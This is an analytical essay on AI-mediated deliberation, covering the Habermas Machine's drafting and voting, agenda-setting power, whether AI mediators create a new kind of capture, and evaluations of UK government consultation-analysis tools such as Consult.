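Choosing the drafts gives a mediator more power than any of this, and it works even if the members' opinions stay fixed and the votes are honest. Suppose five members have positions at 10, 30, 50, 80 and 90 on a scale from 0 (no new housing in a town) to 100 (as much as possible). The group compares the drafts in pairs, as the Schulze method does, and each member prefers the draft nearer to their own position.

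| Drafts offered | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 55 and 85 | 55 beats 20 by three to two, and beats 85 by three to two | 55 |
| 20 and 70 | The members at 50, 80 and 90 choose 70 | 70 |
| 35 and 90 | The members at 10, 30 and 50 choose 35 | 35 |

The same five people have now backed moderate, high and fairly low levels of building. The member at 50 decides every vote because there are two members on either side, and this member takes the nearest draft on offer. A drafter who wanted 90 could get it by offering only 90 and 5, because 90 is 40 points from the deciding member and 5 is 45 points away.

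The drafter can steer the group only by not offering a draft at 50, which would beat any other on the scale. The members can't tell from the ballot that this draft is missing. The member at 50 may dislike both drafts and still be unable to tell whether a better one was possible.

In the Habermas Machine, all the drafts come from one model. If that model rarely wrote drafts around 50 for a group like this one, it would have the same effect as a biased drafter, even though nobody chose the bias. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, an essay published in August 2025 and again in January 2026, Tessler and several of the original researchers concede that the system had no special mechanism to make the drafts diverse or representative. It only prevented the model from offering exact duplicates.

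A different voting rule can fix some problems but not this one. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that the Schulze method lets a bare majority override everybody else. In their example, the model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the insult wins, because the method treats the 99 similar statements as one.

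Chooi and colleagues propose giving minorities a veto in proportion to their size. A group with 30 per cent of the voters could block a statement if all its members preferred more than 70 per cent of the drafts to it. Even a small minority could then block the insult in the example, since its members prefer 99 per cent of the drafts to it. But the veto depends on which drafts exist. In the housing example, two members out of five could block a draft only if both preferred more than 60 per cent of the slate to it. With two drafts on the slate, they could block neither, because the one alternative is only half the slate. For the three slates in the table, the veto rule again picks 55, 70 and 35. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and say that the source of the drafts must be broadly acceptable to the voters.

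They also tested how well a model's own drafts serve different populations. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated voters from descriptions of invented people, and models wrote common-ground statements for them. Each statement's score is roughly the share of voters one would have to ignore before no group could block it, so lower is better. On abortion, statements a model wrote after reading a sample of the voters' views scored about 0.006 for a mixed population and 0.23 for an all-conservative one. A statement picked at random from the conservative voters' own scored 0.18. The gap was much smaller on some other topics, such as healthcare, and simulated conservatives show only how a model imagines conservatives. Even so, the drafts were least acceptable to a group that leaned well to one side, as many real towns do.

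### Agenda-setting power

Political scientists have long studied the same power in legislatures, where a committee chair or party leader decides which proposals come to a vote. The chair still needs a majority to pass anything. On a single scale like the housing one, any member who can propose a draft at 50 defeats the chair. If a decision covers several things at once, such as a transport plan that sets fares, routes and parking, that defence can fail because one majority may prefer plan A to plan B, another B to C, and another C to A.

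Suppose Ana ranks three plans A, B, C, while Ben ranks them B, C, A and Chloe ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C and C beats A. A chair who wants A can hold the vote between B and C first, because B wins and then loses to A. A chair who wants C can start with A against B, because A wins and then loses to C. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when proposals vary along several dimensions, such cycles generally include almost every possible outcome, so a series of majority votes can lead from almost any proposal to almost any other. Ali et al. (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, summarise McKelvey's earlier work as showing that an agenda setter who orders the proposals well is not constrained by the majority's will.

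Later, Feld, Grofman and Miller showed in *Limits on Agenda Control* that it is much easier to move a series of votes towards the centre of opinion than away from it, so realistic agendas will probably end somewhere in the middle. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* describes an older theoretical view that an agenda setter is close to a dictator if people vote sincerely but much weaker if they vote strategically, for instance by backing a second choice to stop something worse. It then shows that the setter has more influence, even over strategic voters, under the wider range of agendas that parliaments use.

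Groups using the Habermas Machine are in some ways better protected than legislators. Two rounds are too few to move a group far from the centre in small steps, and nobody is choosing the drafts with a result in mind. But members lack a legislator's main defence, which is to propose an amendment. They can criticise a draft but can't put their own on the ballot. On the *HABERMOLT* site, however, any user's agent can add a statement to the ballot if it judges that an important position is missing. Members of a Habermas Machine group also can't vote strategically in the predicted election, because they don't cast the votes, but they could overstate their opinions to influence the predictions. The researchers say in their essay that the system assumes sincere input, and they call for more research on how people might game it.

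### The next round starts from the mediator's text

Once the group has chosen a statement, the members criticise it. In a discussion of housing, for example, they now write about whether the chosen paragraph goes too far, rather than about housing in general. The model then writes new drafts based on both the winning statement and the critiques. According to the LessWrong explainer, the revised drafts in the session on compulsory voting were all very similar to the first winner and changed only minor details. One member, who still disagreed with the majority at the end, had stopped taking part by the second round.

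Suppose critiques pull the housing statement ten points back towards the members who lost. If the group began with 70, it moves to 60, and if it began with 35, it moves to 45. Criticism has narrowed the gap between the two outcomes from 35 points to 15 without closing it. The ten-point figure is invented, and with unlimited rounds the group might end up at 50 either way. It might also stop as soon as the text became tolerable. Researchers have to measure whether a small slant fades or grows over many rounds.

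### What the 2024 experiment found

Tessler and colleagues published their results in *Science* in October 2024. Their experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, and most of the data date from January to August 2023. The system ran on versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, so the results come from a model several generations behind those a government would buy today.

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers put 439 people into 75 groups and picked one person at random in each to mediate. These mediators were ordinary participants with some training, and they could earn a generous bonus for statements that the group preferred. The comparison left out the critique stage. Group members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but members still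 endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. Outside raters judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but found no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, which matters more for slant.

The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of members on one side of a question from the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. Scores rose by about eight points on average after a session with the AI mediator. One member of five changing sides moves the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to roughly one person changing sides in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. In another 75 groups, members read and rated each other's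 opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change.

This comparison is good evidence that the mediator's text moved people and that seeing the other opinions was not enough to do so. The mediator therefore steered the group, though nothing so far shows that it steered them in a harmful direction. The human mediators may have had the same effect, since an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds where the group preferred the human's statement.

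The researchers measured whose views the statements reflected using software that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For each question, they placed every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree", then calculated what mixture of majority and minority opinions would put the statement where it was. Minorities made up 29 per cent of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. If the majority's opinions averaged 80 out of 100 and the minority's averaged 20, this increase would move the statement from about 63 to about 58.

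The critiques helped the minority, and members preferred the revised statements to the originals about two times in three. But members' own views more often moved toward the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

Tessler and colleagues also report that 96 per cent of the statements fell within the range of the members' own opinions. That rules out gross misstatements of where the group stood, but it is a weak test for slant. The winning drafts in the housing example, at 55, 70 and 35, would all pass because they lie between 10 and 90. The method also measures only how far a text leans towards yes or no, so it would not detect that a statement had dropped the minority's best argument and kept a weaker one.

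The final experiment was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to match the UK population, who met for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and heard no experts. On five of nine questions, opinion shifted in the same direction across the groups. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not move. Every group had the same mediator, so the groups could have shifted together because its drafts favoured one side. The researchers checked whether groups moved further towards "agree" when more of their statements leaned that way, and found no significant link. The estimated effect was positive but uncertain, so a large effect is unlikely but a small one is possible.

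Critics object to the aim as well as the results. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) cites Volpe's point that Habermas never argued that deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Zaghouani also draws on Palomo Hernández's work on the norms and values built into the machine's design to make the point that the training target and the voting rule each reflect a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement as well as an agreement, and that people may endorse one because they think the process was fair. This is reasonable in principle, but the system still ranks drafts by predicted approval, and a frank account of a disagreement will not always rank highest.

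In a later essay, the researchers are more cautious than in the paper. They warn that errors in the reward model could subtly bias the results, and that such models may predict less well for people who write in non-standard English or another language. They also warn that seeking endorsement from very large groups might produce short, bland statements. For groups of a thousand, they suggest splitting people into tables of ten and finding common ground first at each table, then among the tables, so that members can inspect the text at every level.

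### What members can notice and correct

Members of a Habermas Machine group are best placed to protect their own views. They know what they wrote, so they can see if a statement has dropped or distorted it. They can then say so in a critique, rank the draft low or reject the revision at the end. The rise in minority weight from 0.29 to 0.36 suggests that such complaints have an effect.

Members can do much less to protect anyone else's views. They don't see each other's opinions, so if a statement misrepresents the other four, each of those four can spot only the error about their own opinion. Members can object to the question, but the system has no step for changing it. They never see the 60 drafts that lost in the predicted election or the rankings that the reward model made on their behalf. The essay proposes showing people those predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes during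 the session. It also reports that participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. This is reassuring about the tone of the statements, but it is not evidence about the losing drafts, because participants could not feel pressure from drafts they never saw.

In a live discussion, members hear each other, so they can challenge a recap that leaves out what someone said two minutes ago. They are less likely to notice that the facilitator has asked five questions about cost and one about safety. Members who can dispute a summary at the next session, as at Esch, have another chance to correct it, unlike respondents to a written consultation.

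A right to correct the mediator also does little if people don't use it. On the *HABERMOLT* site, users can edit anything their agent has written for them, and a weekly email points them to the item most likely to misrepresent them. Low and colleagues found that only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site had ever revised one.

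## Whether steering opinion as it forms is a new kind of capture

Critics of AI mediators tend to object either to the mediator's role or to its owner. Some think a system that words a group's conclusion while the members are still making up their minds can do something lobbyists never could, whoever owns it. Others see ordinary corporate capture with a new tool, because the owner is typically a company that wants something from government and now has one more way to get it. Some critics believe both, but the two views lead to different advice for a city that is about to buy such a system.

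### Beside a captured legislator

Steering opinion is arguably a different kind of capture because a lobby that captures a legislator leaves the public's own opinion intact. When congressional aides underestimated support for background checks, surveys could show the error. Voters who learn that a legislator acted against them can complain, back an opponent or demand that the law be repealed. These checks depend on voters having a view that the lobby did not shape. If a mediator shapes that view, a later survey will match the group statement, and the members will agree that it represents them.

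| Question | Lobbying a legislator | Steering a group |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct or opinion changes? | That of a few officials | That of the participants and, through them, the officials |
| When? | Usually once a bill or rule exists | While members are still making up their minds |
| What changes hands? | Money, staff work, information | Nothing |
| Does the target know? | Usually knows whom the lobbyist works for | Knows that a model wrote the text, but not what it left out |
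| Can a rival answer? | Yes, an opposing lobby can | Only if members can put forward their own text |
| How far does it reach? | One office, committee or agency at a time | Every forum that uses the same model |
| Must anyone intend it? | Yes, somebody has to decide to lobby | No, a slant can come from training |
| Can voters undo it? | Yes, by replacing the legislator or repealing the law | They can reject the recommendation, unless they have come to agree with it |

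Lobbying usually leaves evidence because somebody pays for it. Reporters could compare Citigroup's recommendations with the House bill and count the matching lines. An AI mediator gives participants only a convenient text, so investigators have no payment to trace, and much of the evidence of steering is in drafts the system discarded.

The row on reach draws on *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, where Lazar and Manuali (2024) accept that the officials who summarise consultations are biased too. But each official can read only so much, so their biases are likely to cancel out over many consultations, whereas one model can carry the same bias into all of them. Suppose 100 officials each summarise one consultation, and each misjudges the balance of opinion by about 5 percentage points in a random direction. Their errors would average out to about half a point. A model that leans 2 points the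 same way every time would be more accurate than the typical official on any single consultation, but it would still push all 100 decisions in one direction.

This works only if the officials' errors are independent, and they often aren't. On background checks, nearly all the congressional aides erred in the same direction. People who share an office, training or business contacts can make errors as uniform as those of software.

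### Power over what people want

The best-known account of this kind of influence is *Power: A Radical View* (1974, expanded in 2005), by the political theorist Steven Lukes. Lukes was responding to two rival ways of studying power. Robert Dahl had examined decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, recording who proposed each measure, who blocked it and who got their way, and found that different groups won on different issues. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that powerful people also keep matters from coming to a decision. Lukes thought this objection didn't go far enough, because all three men looked for power only where they could find a conflict or at least a grievance. He argued that people may have no grievance because someone has shaped what they want, so treating the absence of complaint as proof of agreement rules out "false or manipulated consensus" by definition.

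The housing example, in which a mediator that offered drafts at 20 and 70 got a majority for 70, shows how the three approaches differ. Dahl would record a fair vote that three members won. Bachrach and Baratz would notice that a draft at 50 never reached the ballot and identify a member who would have complained about its absence. But if this member defends the winning statement to friends for a month and comes to think that 70 is about right, nobody is left to complain. If the group then voted again with a draft at 50 on the ballot, 70 would win fairly.

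Mathematical work on AI influence has mostly not addressed how AI shapes what people want. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which models how people lose control to an AI adviser, covers the power to change what someone does or shrink their options, but leaves the shaping of wants to future work.

Lukes also does not require that anyone intend to exercise power. In his account, the bias of a system can persist through habits and institutional practices that no individual chose. Lukes (2012) adds that power can be hidden even from those who hold it. On this account, an AI mediator whose training happens to favour one side would therefore exercise power over a group.

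There are serious objections to Lukes. Nelson Polsby, Dahl's ally in this debate, had argued that observers who claim to know people's real interests can dismiss any opinion they dislike as a delusion. James Scott, who studied slavery, serfdom and caste, held that dominated people usually know their position well and only pretend to accept it. Something similar may happen in a mediated group, where a member can endorse a statement just to end the session. Steering of that kind would distort the record without changing the member's opinion.

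Lukes answered Polsby that claims about real interests must rest on evidence that could prove them wrong. Such evidence is hard to get for a whole social class but fairly easy to get for an AI mediator, because researchers can give similar groups different mediators, or none, and compare the results, as Tessler and colleagues did. The comparison groups give a good estimate of a steered group's separate will, so it is too strong to say that the group has none to appeal to. But a city that runs one assembly with one mediator has no comparison group.

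Lukes later called it a mistake to define power as affecting people against their interests, because power over others can also be used for their good. A mediator that helps five people find a compromise they welcome has influenced them without wronging them. Anyone who objects to steering therefore needs a standard for when it is wrong. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots influence people's opinions, describes two common worries that could serve as one. A model's influence might tilt political support towards one side, or it might change people's opinions in ways unrelated to the truth.

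### Why the losing side should accept the result

Lazar and Manuali are mostly concerned with people on the losing side of a decision. A democracy has to get people with opposed interests to live with decisions they dislike, and a majority vote helps because anyone can understand it and check the count. If a language model writes the statement that settles a dispute, the losers probably can't rerun it and get the same result. They also can't inspect how it weighed their views or rule out tampering. Lazar and Manuali conclude that procedures for settling competing claims must be fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable, and that language models cannot now meet those conditions and arguably never will.

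This objection is weaker when members vote on the final text, as Habermas Machine groups do. But they still can't check the predicted election that decides which drafts they see.

Lazar and Manuali also doubt that politics needs help from AI mediators. They argue that public debate on a contested issue seldom lacks proposals, and that statements that win approval in an experiment may simply be vague enough to hide the disagreement. Participants in these experiments were willing to compromise and had little at stake. If a motorway or a tax were being decided, people would read the same text more suspiciously, and someone would have a reason to manipulate the model.

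Lazar and Manuali advise keeping language models away from formal decisions and using them in the informal public sphere, the unofficial discussion in which people get information, argue and hold leaders to account. Models could moderate online content, reorder social media feeds, translate official information or argue people out of conspiracy theories, though they did not think the models of the time could be trusted to do this. They also think models could summarise consultations well, once someone has worked out what makes a good summary and tested for it.

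If the main danger is steering opinion as it forms, this advice moves the model closer to that danger. Most people form their political opinions in the informal sphere, long before any assembly meets. Hearing from many sources protects them there, but that protection weakens if a few companies' models come to supply or filter most of what they hear.

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects to making agreement the goal. The Habermas Machine takes members' opinions as given and searches for the text most likely to win their approval, whereas theorists of deliberation expect people to work out what they want by giving each other reasons. Some members did change their minds, but they never exchanged arguments directly, so Palomo Hernández attributes the change to a text built from predictions of what they would accept. That is a little unfair to the system, because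 its statements do pass on other members' reasons, though only those kept in the drafting.

Palomo Hernández makes a similar complaint about the agenda. A model generated the questions from examples that included whether horoscopes are good for people to read but left out the regulation of big technology companies. Another example was whether to "further increase taxes for corporations", where "further" may suggest that those taxes have already gone up a lot. The researchers also removed questions that they thought likely to provoke extreme or offensive replies, and did not publish how they decided. Such a process fails two requirements that Palomo Hernández draws from Habermas: people must be able to dispute anything, including the procedure, and every result must stay open to later challenge. But Palomo Hernández concedes that the questions are not strictly part of the machine. A group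 could choose its own.

In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe (2025) accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and whether it makes room for people's different moral outlooks. Volpe treats this as a practical question about people's autonomy in a future they will share with AI.

Many of these criticisms would apply equally to a human mediator whose fee depended on reaching an agreement. Palomo Hernández writes that many of the same faults occur in other organised deliberation and that the machine reproduces or worsens them. The criticisms are good reasons to be wary of agreement as a target, but weaker evidence that AI has created a new kind of capture.

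### The company behind the model

People who see AI steering of opinion as ordinary corporate capture begin by asking who owns the model, who pays for it and who writes its instructions. If a city holds an assembly on whether to allow a new data centre and buys its AI mediator from the company that wants to build it, people can object to the conflict of interest without a theory of how opinions form.

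The public body that convenes a process also has interests, and it can use an assembly as public relations by presenting a decision it already favoured as the wish of ordinary citizens. In the European Commission's citizens' panels of 2023, the organisers' team analysed the discussions, pooled the separate groups' proposals and put together the final set for the vote. The panel on virtual worlds ended with business-friendly recommendations, including one that the EU and its member states should cooperate closely with the private sector. This doesn't show that the organisers wanted that outcome, but they were in a position to influence it, and would have been even without AI. When a convener brings in a model, the model's supplier is also in a position to influence the outcome.

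The supplier may also gain from the publicity. Palomo Hernández argues that publishing the Habermas Machine works as marketing for Google, which owns the laboratory that built it, because people who come to see AI as a peacemaker worry less about its risks and demand less regulation. The Habermas-Rawls blog's *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025) reports a *Süddeutsche Zeitung* article in which Habermas complained that the project was apparently using his name for promotion and had misunderstood his theory. Lazar and Manuali observe that technology companies funded many of the experiments in AI-assisted democracy and that some people might dismiss them as "democracy-washing", but they themselves prefer to judge the projects on their merits. That seems right for the question of slant, since a company can publish research for the publicity and still build a fair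 mediator.

Evidence about the companies' wider behaviour comes from Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, who set out to catalogue how AI companies influence their own regulation. A group of seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports and, after a literature review, drew up a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political donations
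- conflicting roles, such as officials who move to companies they used to regulate
- pressure through the market, such as setting technical standards without other interested parties
- elusion of the law, which includes both ignoring laws and stretching their meaning
- influence on knowledge and public debate, such as funding research or playing down risks

Two members of the team then independently labelled each of 100 news articles, 25 from the experts' collection and 75 Reuters stories from the months around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. The most common category was influence on knowledge and debate, followed by elusion of the law. In 49 articles they also found an argument for the companies' position, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 per cent of all articles) or is mere red tape (15 per cent).

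These counts are rough. Before discussing their differences, the two labellers chose the same mechanisms for only 21 articles, and for 35 they had none in common. The counts also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 10 of the 25 articles from the experts' collection, which was built around regulation and capture, but in only 2 of the 75 Reuters stories. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or whether the mechanisms changed any rule. Many of the 249 instances would fail Carpenter and Moss's test, because breaking a rule, as a company does when it ignores copyright law, is different from influencing the rule-maker.

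Still, the study makes it hard to think of AI companies as disinterested suppliers. It covers companies whose models a government might well choose for a consultation, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's owner, Alphabet. None of the study's 27 mechanisms covers a company's model summarising the public's comments or drafting a group's statement, although "direct involvement in rulemaking" comes close.

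After the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked for public comments on AI policy, researchers ran an experiment in which language models summarised the replies. According to Lazar and Manuali, the models often changed the meaning in subtle but significant ways. A government that relied on such a summary would be using an AI company's product to learn what the public thinks of AI companies.

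### How much of it is new

Companies and governments influenced beliefs long before language models existed. Greider described deep lobbying in 1992, Kwak described bank regulators who had absorbed the industry's outlook, and the Manne Institute's course changed how federal judges decided cases. In the 1970s, Lukes listed control of information, the mass media and upbringing as everyday ways of shaping what people want. *Navigating the Lobbying Landscape* (2025) describes how lobbyists increasingly use social networks and mass communication to build public support for a policy or reduce resistance to it.

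*Polarization by Design* (2025) treats AI as a cheaper way to shape public opinion, which states and parties have always done through school curricula, public broadcasting and propaganda. In its model, an elite can pay to shift public support before a majority vote, but may later want a different policy. If 80 per cent of people favour a measure and the elite turns against it, the elite must win over more than 30 per cent of the public. If 51 per cent favour it, barely more than 1 per cent is enough. An elite that intervenes therefore does best to keep the public evenly divided, and cheaper persuasion lets it do so faster. A mediator trained to win wide endorsement moves people towards agreement, so an elite that wanted to keep them divided would have to change what the model was trained to do.

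Influencing beliefs is therefore not new, but an AI mediator's ability to both shape opinion and write the official record of it seems to be. A think tank that shifts people's views doesn't run the polls that measure them, and a company that advertises doesn't count the votes, so the measurement can expose the influence. If a mediator nudges a group towards 70 and then reports that the group believes 70, the report is accurate. Members will confirm it, and an official who checks will find nothing wrong. A human secretariat that drafts an assembly's recommendations has some of the same power, but the assembly's members usually hear one another argue, and the same secretariat rarely serves hundreds of assemblies at once.

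How far this applies depends on the mediator's role. In a written consultation, respondents settle their views before the model sees them, and an official who doubts the summary can read the original replies. A slanted summary resembles the misjudgements of the congressional aides and belongs with the older kinds of capture, in which a captured or careless intermediary misreports public opinion without changing it. The case for a new kind of capture is strongest when the mediator drafts or facilitates for people who have not made up their minds.

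The effect on the wider public is small so far. The AI-mediated virtual assembly that Tessler and colleagues ran had 200 members. It left everyone else's opinions in the UK unaffected, and a pollster could still have asked for them. A public will formed independently of AI mediators would be much harder to find if the same few models also ran discussions in schools, political parties and workplaces.

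### When nobody meant it

The ownership account does not explain distortions that arise without an interested owner. Suppose a city ran a freely available model on its own computers, published the instructions and had no stake in the result. Nobody with an interest would own, pay for or instruct the mediator, but a model trained to win endorsement would still tend to drop unpopular arguments. Nobody would intend this or consistently gain from it, so it would not be capture under the Carpenter and Moss test.

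An unintended slant can still turn into capture. Suppose an audit finds that a mediator's summaries regularly play down objections to new roads, which suits a construction firm that advises the council. Until then, nobody was to blame. If the council reads the audit and keeps the mediator because the summaries are convenient, the slant becomes intentional. The ownership account then applies again, though the blame may lie with the council as the buyer, and the company that made the model may have had no part in it.

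The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of anyone's capacity to interfere with you arbitrarily, whether or not they use it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies this to a hypothetical superintelligent ruler, and argues that even a perfectly kind one would dominate citizens who had no effective way to contest its decisions. A supplier that can change a mediator's behaviour overnight without telling the participants has a smaller power of the same sort. On this view, the participants have grounds to object even if the supplier never changes anything. The standard is demanding, since human secretariats and facilitators can also interfere, and what matters is whether members can challenge them.

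Researchers could narrow the disagreement by giving the same set of opinions to models from several companies, with identical instructions, and comparing the statements they produce. If each model's statements favoured its maker's interests, ownership would be the main problem. If they all leaned the same way on subjects where no AI company has a stake, such as school uniforms or bin collections, the cause would more likely be how developers train models or the task of finding agreement. A common slant on AI regulation would not rule out ownership as the cause, because the companies share some interests there.

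### What a city should do

Someone who blames the mediator's owner can borrow from earlier efforts to limit industry influence. Birhane and colleagues pass on recommendations from the OECD and from research on tobacco control, including participation by a wider range of interests, public access to information, binding rules for contact between government and industry, and protection of research from company influence. For an AI mediator, this would mean barring any supplier with a stake in the question, publishing the contract and the instructions, and having an independent party pay for the audits. These rules cost little, and public bodies already have similar ones for other suppliers.

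Someone who blames the mediator's job itself would find them insufficient. On that view, members need to be able to put their own drafts on the ballot, reject the question and reopen the result later, and the final decision should rest on a vote that people can count. Organisers should also have a second mediator, human or machine, work from the same opinions, so that members can see what another would have written. A second set of drafts costs little compared with bringing an assembly together for several weekends.

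Testing the model itself would help under either account. *Polistemics* (2026), a method for evaluating models that pass on political information, proposes scoring each answer for whether it represents its source accurately, avoids pushing a judgement, and expresses no more certainty than the evidence allows. It warns that a model can score well on average while serving some parties worse than others, so a city would need separate scores for each side.

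The advice conflicts on who should run the mediators. A single good, publicly owned model would address concerns about companies, but it would word the conclusions of every assembly in the country while under the control of the government those assemblies are supposed to advise. Competing private suppliers would provide variety but bring back the conflicts of interest. A city could instead run models from several makers on its own computers, which would address much of both problems. This arrangement would not remove any slant the models share, and models trained on similar text for similar purposes may well share some.

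## The case that AI mediation weakens capture

Defenders of AI mediation compare it with current government processes, which interest groups already influence. Companies file most of the comments on some technical rules, and officials often advise ministers using summaries that other people wrote. A model could read every comment, prompt quiet people to speak and follow instructions that outsiders can inspect. If it did these things well, the process would be harder for lobbies to capture than the current one.

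### Fishkin's trilemma

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that three democratic goals conflict with one another. Political equality means that everyone's voice or vote counts the same, inclusion means that as many people as possible take part, and deliberation means that they think carefully about the issue. A national vote is equal and inclusive, but voters need not deliberate. An online forum lets any number of people argue, but organised interests may dominate it. A deliberative poll, in which a sample of the public discusses an issue after reading balanced material, is equal and thoughtful but hard to extend to a whole country.

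In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, several of the Habermas Machine's designers suggest that AI could ease this trade-off. Much of the problem is the time it takes to hear everyone. If each person speaks for three minutes, ten people need half an hour and a thousand people need 50 hours. A model can read a thousand short opinions almost at once, and leading models could take in about a thousand times more text at one time in 2025 than in 2022.

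AI could also help groups that cannot afford experts. These groups tend to drop out of rulemaking when the record grows too large to follow. Weinberg lists tools that might keep them involved, such as plain-language summaries of technical documents, translation, and forums where people can contribute at any hour. Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyze more than 4,000 long responses on a disputed land-use question. Lobbies can use the same tools, but a trade association with a dozen analysts should gain less from them than a residents' group with none.

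This eases the trade-off only in part. When a model summarizes a thousand people's opinions, each person may learn no more of the others' reasons than the summary contains. The Habermas Machine's designers also accept that people who meet only through software may not develop the trust and empathy that develop in person.

### How far human analysts agree

Officials or contractors who analyse a written consultation by hand usually list themes, such as "cost" or "safety", and mark which ones each reply mentions. Civil servants had no standard process for this, according to *Consult*, the UK science and technology department's public record of its AI tool for analysing consultations. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* puts the cost of a manual analysis at up to £100,000, and the work can take months.

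People who sort replies by theme often disagree. In an early test of the tool, two policy advisers each sorted 200 replies to each of three questions, and they chose the same themes only 62 per cent of the time. A senior adviser then chose the themes they thought were correct. The AI matched these 62 per cent of the time, compared with 70 to 73 per cent for the two advisers. However, the advisers made procedural mistakes, such as skipping a reply, in 29 of 1,200 cases.

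The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) has more data on a second tool, which the department built with the Alan Turing Institute. It measures agreement with a statistic called kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will often agree by luck:

kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

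Suppose a theme occurs in one reply in ten, and two coders each mark 10 per cent of replies at random. They will agree on 82 per cent of replies, mostly because both leave the theme unmarked. If real coders agree on 92 per cent, they have gained 10 of the 18 percentage points possible above chance. That gives a kappa of about 0.56, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

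Across 8,598 replies, human coders agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.52, and the tool agreed with them at 0.56. People recruited online had coded nearly all of those replies. When two researchers at the department independently coded 50 replies to one question, their kappa was 0.77, while the tool's was only 0.60 on the same question. The sample is small, but it suggests that the tool codes about as well as trained people recruited online and may do worse than professionals.

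The figures support the defenders' claim that the analysis a minister receives depends partly on who did the reading, but they don't show that human coders favour anyone. Two coders can disagree often without leaning towards the same side.

### Consult in use

The team that built Consult, the science department's tool, has published the tool's code and several evaluations. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes how the tool works. A language model reads all the replies to a question and proposes a list of themes. The officials running the consultation can add, reword or remove themes before approving the list. The model then marks which approved themes each reply mentions, and a dashboard shows the totals alongside the original replies.

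According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the tool sorted the more than 50,000 responses to the Independent Water Commission's 2025 review in about two hours for £240, or roughly half a penny each. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, about a second and a half per response, so they presumably checked a sample. The team also reviewed responses from "stakeholders" in detail by hand. If that means companies and other organisations, as it usually does in consultations, people read the best-organised respondents' submissions and left most of the public's to the tool.

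The government also reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time. This comparison favours Consult, because when the two groups disagreed, matching either one counted as agreement.

The F1 score is a fairer measure because it compares two sets of answers at a time and gives partial credit. If Consult marks themes A and B on a reply and a reviewer marks A, B and C, all of Consult's themes match the reviewer's (100 per cent), but it found only two of the reviewer's three (67 per cent). F1 combines these percentages into a score of 0.8. On the water review, Consult scored 0.79 against one group of experts and 0.82 against the other, and the two groups scored 0.74 against each other. On an earlier Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, Consult scored 0.76 and ranked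 the themes in almost the same order as the expert reviewers (French, Ryall and colleagues, 2026, *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report*).

The largest test used a consultation on disability benefits, and 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers. Consult scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, and pairs of reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. But reviewers saw Consult's themes first and changed whatever they thought was wrong, typically spending 19 seconds on an answer. People who start from a suggestion tend to stay near it, an effect known as anchoring. The Department for Transport's tool scored 0.93 when reviewers corrected its work and 0.75 when humans had coded the replies without seeing its work. Those two tests used different questions, so anchoring may not explain the whole gap.

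The scores also vary with how the review is run. The benefits consultation received a separate batch of answers through a campaign website. When two people reviewed each of these answers, Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against them, slightly below the 0.48 they scored against each other. In a later phase, when one person reviewed each answer, Consult scored about 0.86. Officials may have improved the list of themes in between, but such a large jump makes either figure hard to rely on.

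The benefits test also found that Consult consistently missed themes in answers across the questions. Reviewers added 19,047 theme markings and removed only 6,498. This had little effect on the order of the common themes, which moved by half a place on average. But the ranking left out any theme that occurred in fewer than 5 per cent of answers to a question, so for a question with 5,000 answers it could exclude a concern shared by as many as 249 people.

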